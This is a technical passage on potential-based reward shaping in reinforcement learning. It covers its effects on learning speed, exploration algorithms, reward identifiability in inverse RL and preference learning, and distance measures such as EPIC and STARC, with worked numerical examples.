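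The results were less reliable when every step earned −1. Some matched runs converged very quickly, while others didn't converge. Wandering forever is worth r/(1 − γ) = −20 here, so the equivalent unshaped learner starts at Φ − 20. A step that ends the episode has a target of only −1, so ending the episode anywhere seems a large improvement. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero when the 250-step limit stopped an episode, and some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. Treating the limit as an interruption and keeping the ordinary potential would remove this false incentive to return there.

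The shift also helped a deep Q-network, which is a Q-learner with a neural network in place of the table. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and every step earns a reward of −1. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. Over ten runs per setting, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and it learned the best policies with 1. This agrees with the formula. Untrained networks usually gave values between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the recommended shift is within 0.01 of 1.

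### Shaping with a limited view

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) is a larger test of what shaping does during learning. It uses PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and trains a separate network, the critic, to estimate state values. The equivalence has a counterpart for the critic, since a shaped critic that outputs V − Φ has the same errors as an unshaped critic that outputs V. This requires zero potential at terminal states, correct treatment of time limits and rewards on their original scale. Khabibullaev and Dandekar rescaled the rewards during training, so the match is only approximate in their experiments.

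Their agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of wall or lava with a single opening. The agents had no memory and saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the shortest path around obstacles. There were 160 runs of 3 million steps each, with ten runs per condition. The table gives the average area under the success curve, where 1 would mean success throughout training.

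| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped with lava, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they didn't find the opening. The evidence for its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007). With a wall, unshaped agents already did well, and the straight-line potential slowed learning with the smaller view. None of the 20 runs that rewarded progress without penalizing moving back learned the task, which is the same problem as in the bicycle example.

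Shaping also increased early deaths. With the larger view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. Both potentials were negative at non-terminal states and zero at terminal states, including lava. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step forward. Reaching the goal still gives a higher discounted return, but an untrained agent responds to the immediate reward first.

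The low score in the last row of the table comes mainly from three runs in which the agent never learned and moved in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive shaping reward that a negative potential gives for standing still. They added 1 to the potential, which made this reward negative, but the agent still never learned in two of ten new runs. They suggest, but didn't test, that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ because Φ depends on the agent's position on the full map, which the agent can't see.

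### When a hint provably saves samples

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, write that shaping and initialization have the same effects only under "unrealistically strict conditions". They mean the requirement, which both of Wiewiora's theorems assume, that both learners see the same sequence of samples. But if two agents use Q-tables and the same advantage-based policy, applying the theorems step by step shows that every learning history is equally likely for both, so the agents don't need to be fed the same samples. The criticism is fairer for neural networks and for algorithms that use the potential in other ways.

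Li and colleagues' own algorithm is of this second kind. It modifies Q-UCB, a form of Q-learning that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and uses potentials chosen to overestimate the optimal state values. Their bound on regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with optimal behaviour, grows with H⁵ for actions that the potential helps to rule out and with H⁶ for the rest, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The potential shapes the rewards, but it also sets the size of the bonus and caps the value estimates. Wiewiora's theorem therefore doesn't show that this learner is equivalent to ordinary Q-UCB with different initial Q-values.

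For some algorithms, potential-based shaping alone doesn't change exploration. R-max learns a model of the task, treats insufficiently explored states as highly rewarding, and solves the model again whenever it has explored another state sufficiently. Grześ shows that if terminal and unexplored states have zero potential, shaping leaves R-max's exploration unchanged, however informative the potential is elsewhere. R-max solves each model completely, so its policy doesn't depend on starting values. To guide its exploration, the designer has to give different potentials to the unexplored states.

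Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, put the hint into the exploration method itself. Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, also learns a model and adds bonuses for rarely tried actions. The designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ of the optimal state values V*, with a factor β such that V* ≤ βṼ everywhere. The algorithm uses Ṽ in two ways:

- It scales the exploration bonuses by Ṽ, so it spends less effort on states that the hint rates poorly.
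- It caps every state's estimated value at βṼ, which lets it reject bad actions sooner.

With high probability, the regret after T episodes is provably at most the sum of two terms. The first grows with log T. The second is the usual bound for the unmodified algorithm, which grows with √T, but it counts only the states that the hint couldn't rule out. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on one side, a good hint can remove the other half from the search.

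This saving doesn't conflict with Wiewiora's theorem, because UCBVI-Shaped never adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. It also keeps using the hint, applying its cap every time it plans, whereas the starting value of a Q-table entry fades with each update. With a learning rate of 0.1, that value keeps only about 35% of its direct weight after ten updates and 0.5% after fifty.

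## Which reward functions count as equivalent, and why reward learning depends on it

So far, the designer has known the reward function and added a hint to it. In reward learning, an algorithm infers the reward function from data about what people want. The data may be demonstrations, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours. Usually many reward functions fit such data equally well, and if they all predict the same data, collecting more won't distinguish between them. The reward is then only partially identifiable. Ng and Russell acknowledged this problem in 2000, in a paper that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes as the first to introduce IRL formally.

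Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a precise test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Two reward functions are equivalent for a data source if they would produce the same data, and equivalent for a use if they give the same result, such as the same optimal policies. The data are sufficient for a use if any two rewards equivalent for the data source are also equivalent for that use. A reward function therefore belongs to many equivalence classes, one for each data source or use. The analysis assumes unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the algorithm supposes.

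### Q-values and policies

The optimal Q-values fix almost everything about the reward. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the expected reward of each state and action:

E[R(s,a,s')] = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max_b Q*(s',b)]

In the A-B-G example, Q*(A,on) is 9 and the best value in B is 10, so the reward for "on" in A must be 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The shaped learner's Q-values for these converge to 5 and 2, which give 5 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.2, the shaped reward for the same step. We can therefore use Q-values to tell a shaped reward from the original.

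The Q-values determine the reward function up to S'-redistribution, a change of reward across possible next states that keeps the expected reward for each state and action the same. Suppose that "on" in B reaches G only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in B. Rewards of 10 for success and 0 for failure average 5, and so do rewards of 6 and 4, so both pairs give the same Q-values. S'-redistribution also allows any change to the rewards of impossible transitions.

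Policies contain less information. Many IRL algorithms assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses actions by applying a softmax with temperature 1/β to the optimal Q-values, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. Shaping leaves the gap between the Q-values of the two actions in A at 0.9, so with β = 1 the demonstrator chooses "on" with probability 0.71 with or without shaping.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to S'-redistribution and potential shaping. This is because if two rewards lead to the same policy, their Q-values can differ only by some number h(s) in each state. By the Bellman equation, their expected rewards then differ by h(s) − γE[h(s')], which is the average shaping reward for the potential Φ = −h. The same result holds for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, who maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping choices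 random.

Economists found this kind of ambiguity earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of repeated choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite tables to general state and action spaces. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends it to agents that don't discount by powers of γ. It defines shaping as a shift in the optimal Q-values by −Φ(s) and proves that, for every potential Φ, some reward function produces that shift.

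Because of this ambiguity, a reward function can fit the demonstrations while doing little more than restating the demonstrator's behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that log π(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities, is such a reward. With this reward and a temperature of 1, the soft value of each state is log Σ_b π(b|s) = log 1 = 0. The soft Q-values therefore equal log π(a|s), and the softmax rule turns them back into π. This reward is the true reward shaped by the demonstrator's soft state values under the true reward, with the shaping term averaged over next states.

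### One environment or all of them

An optimal demonstrator reveals less than a Boltzmann-rational one, because the data don't show how much worse the rejected actions are. Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action. (Otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would fit any demonstrator.) The data then fix the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. A change from R₁ to R₂ is of this type if some function Ψ over states satisfies

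E[R₂(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ is the optimal value function for R₂: optimal actions attain it and all others fall short. We can choose any Ψ, set the rewards of the optimal actions to match it, and make the other actions worse by any amount.

For example, a bonus of 0.5 for staying in A makes staying there forever worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Going straight to G is still worth 9, so the optimal policy doesn't change, but the ranking of the other policies does. Staying in A forever and moving to B and staying there were both worth 0, and now staying in A is better.

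This bonus isn't potential-based, but it doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, which applies only when F must be safe for every reward and transition model. Here both are fixed. If the reward at G were 5 instead of 10, the direct route would be worth 4.5, and the same bonus would make staying in A optimal.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given MDP if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Data from a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator are therefore enough to rank every policy correctly, as long as the demonstrator behaves that way, but data from an optimal demonstrator are not enough.

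### Comparisons of trajectories

When the data are choices between two behaviours, the usual model says that a person prefers behaviour 2 to behaviour 1 with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the discounted returns. With unlimited data, these probabilities give the exact difference between any two returns.

Shaping lowers the return of a whole trajectory by the potential Φ of its start state. If every trajectory starts in A, the return of A → B → G falls from 9 to 5 and the return of staying in A forever falls from 0 to −4. The difference is still 9, so people's choices don't change. If some trajectories start in B, shaping can change those choices and so be detected. The return of B → G falls from 10 to 2, so someone who slightly preferred it to A → B → G would now usually choose A → B → G. Shaping is therefore undetectable from noisy comparisons of whole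 trajectories only if Φ is equal at all start states. These comparisons also can't determine the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach.

Comparing fragments removes the ambiguity about shaping. The one-step fragments A → B and A → A both have a return of 0, so people choose between them at random. With shaping, the returns are 3.2 and −0.4, and with β = 1 people choose A → B about 97% of the time. Shaping changes their choices because finite fragments keep the boundary term. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. Their proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If people only compare fragments of equal length, adding a constant to every reward still doesn't change their choices.

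Someone who compares trajectory fragments without error provides less information about the reward than someone who sometimes makes mistakes. In the noisy model, the error rate shows how close two returns are, while error-free choices show only which is higher. In some MDPs, even unlimited error-free comparisons aren't enough to determine which policies are optimal.

| What the data determine | Changes to the reward that remain possible | Enough to rank all policies? |
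|---|---|---|
| Optimal Q-values | S'-redistribution | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy | S'-redistribution, potential shaping | Yes |
| Policy ordering | S'-redistribution, potential shaping, positive scaling | Yes |
| Set of optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving transformation | No |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ at all start states, rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
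| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |

### Measuring the distance between rewards

To test a reward-learning algorithm on a task with a known reward, researchers need to measure how close the learned reward is to the true one. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because shaping can give equivalent rewards very different values. In the example, the two rewards for entering G differ by 8.

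Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that removes shaping first. It replaces each reward function with a canonical form:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

Here the capital letters S, A and S' stand for states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. If m is the average potential under the state distribution, shaping adds the following to the four terms:

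[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + [γ²m − γΦ(s')] − [γm − Φ(s)] − [γ²m − γm] = 0

EPIC then computes the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical forms over a chosen distribution of transitions. The correlation also removes the effect of positive scaling. If the distribution covers all transitions, a distance of zero means the rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling, so they have the same optimal policies under every transition model.

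Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on rewards learned for a maze. With transitions from a random policy, two of the learned rewards had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. Two others had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them did far worse. The same pattern held in a second maze with the wall in a different place. But the distance depends on which transitions are used. They also built a reward with a false goal that a random policy rarely reaches. Its distance was 0.02 with random transitions, but 0.40 when they mixed in an expert's behaviour.

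EPIC doesn't remove S'-redistribution, so it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies alike in the environment of interest. It also evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that their values may be inaccurate. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that remove both shaping and S'-redistribution. One version picks any fixed policy π and uses its value function V as the potential:

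c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

The policy π always chooses "on". Under the original reward, V is 9 in A and 10 in B. The formula gives 0 for "on" in both states, and for "stay" it gives −0.9 in A and −1 in B. Under the shaped reward, V is 5 in A and 2 in B, but the formula gives the same four numbers. STARC then rescales the results and measures the distance between them.

Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies alike under the transition model and discount rate used in the calculation. A small distance also limits how much true reward an agent can lose by using the learned reward to choose between policies. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs, the version above had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates in large environments are less reliable. In a simulated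 robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. This pair still had a smaller estimated distance than the others.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) builds on EPIC for cases where the data contain few of the possible transitions. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent that prepares for the worst reward function in a given set. To make the search smaller, the paper merges rewards that differ only by shaping. Merging can change which reward is the worst, because shaping subtracts a constant from every policy's return. The worst case stays the same if the potential averages zero over start states.

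### Equivalent rewards as different starting points

These results build on Ng and colleagues' theorem, not Wiewiora's. The EPIC and STARC papers don't cite Wiewiora. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues cite only his 2003 paper with Cottrell and Elkan, once, in an appendix on rewards that depend on more than the current transition.

Wiewiora's theorem suggests that someone who judges a learned reward by training an agent on it for a limited time could reject a correct reward, although this is an inference and not a result from these papers. Suppose that two learned rewards differ only by a shaping term with potential Φ, and that a tabular Q-learner trains on each, starting from zero. By the theorem, this is equivalent to training on one of the rewards from two different starting tables. The two rewards have the same optimal policies and an EPIC distance of zero, but the agent may learn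 much more slowly on one of them if its implied starting values are poor.

A reward-learning algorithm also has to pick one member of the class. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds a normalization condition to select a unique one. By Wiewiora's theorem, this choice of potential also sets the effective initial Q-values of a tabular learner that later trains on the reward. The log-probability reward is a favourable choice because, in a deterministic environment, a soft Q-learner that starts from zero and trains on it makes the same updates as one that starts from the demonstrator's soft state values and trains on the true reward.

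Changing the initial Q-values cannot, in general, reproduce the effect of S'-redistribution. For example, if two next states are equally likely, replacing their rewards of 10 and 0 with 6 and 4 keeps the average target the same but changes the individual updates.

### A new discount rate or a new environment

Shaping is neutral only for the discount rate it was built for. If the shaping reward uses γ₁ and the agent uses γ₂, then

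γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s')

The part in brackets is harmless, but the last term is an extra reward for entering s'. Suppose the designer of the A-B-G task builds the shaping with γ₁ = 0.9 and sets the potential to minus the number of steps to the goal, so Φ(A) = −2, Φ(B) = −1 and Φ(G) = 0. An agent with γ₂ = 0.99 then gets 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 for each step it stays in A. Staying there forever is worth 0.2/0.01 = 20, while going straight to G is worth only 1.1 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.99.

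A learned reward can contain unintended shaping of this kind. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study several errors in the model of the demonstrator, including a wrong discount rate, and conclude that very mild errors can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. A reward can be rebuilt for a new discount rate if the optimal values are known, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) guarantees only that its construction preserves the optimal policies, not the policy ordering.

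S'-redistribution causes a separate problem when a learned reward is used in an environment with different transition probabilities. Suppose again that "on" in B succeeds half the time during training. An algorithm that can't detect S'-redistribution might learn a reward of −10 for reaching G and 20 for failing, because the average is still 5. If "on" succeeds 80% of the time in the new environment, its average learned reward is −4, while the true average is 8. An agent trained on the learned reward there would do best never to choose "on" in B.

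Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities of a state and action differ between two environments, S'-redistribution can give that state and action any expected reward in the new environment without changing the expected reward in the old one. This is possible because two different probability distributions over next states are linearly independent, so the two expected rewards can be set separately. Potential shaping alone, by contrast, preserves the policy ordering under every transition model if γ stays the same.

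The result relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the state and action, S'-redistribution alone changes nothing. But such a reward can still include a shaping term averaged over the next states of the training environment, which is equivalent to shaping followed by S'-redistribution. With Φ(B) = 8, Φ(G) = 0 and a success rate of one half, the average shaping reward for "on" in B is 0.9 × 4 − 8 = −4.4. At a success rate of 80%, it would have to be 0.9 × 1.6 − 8 = −6.56 to remain neutral, so the learned reward overvalues "on" by 2.16.
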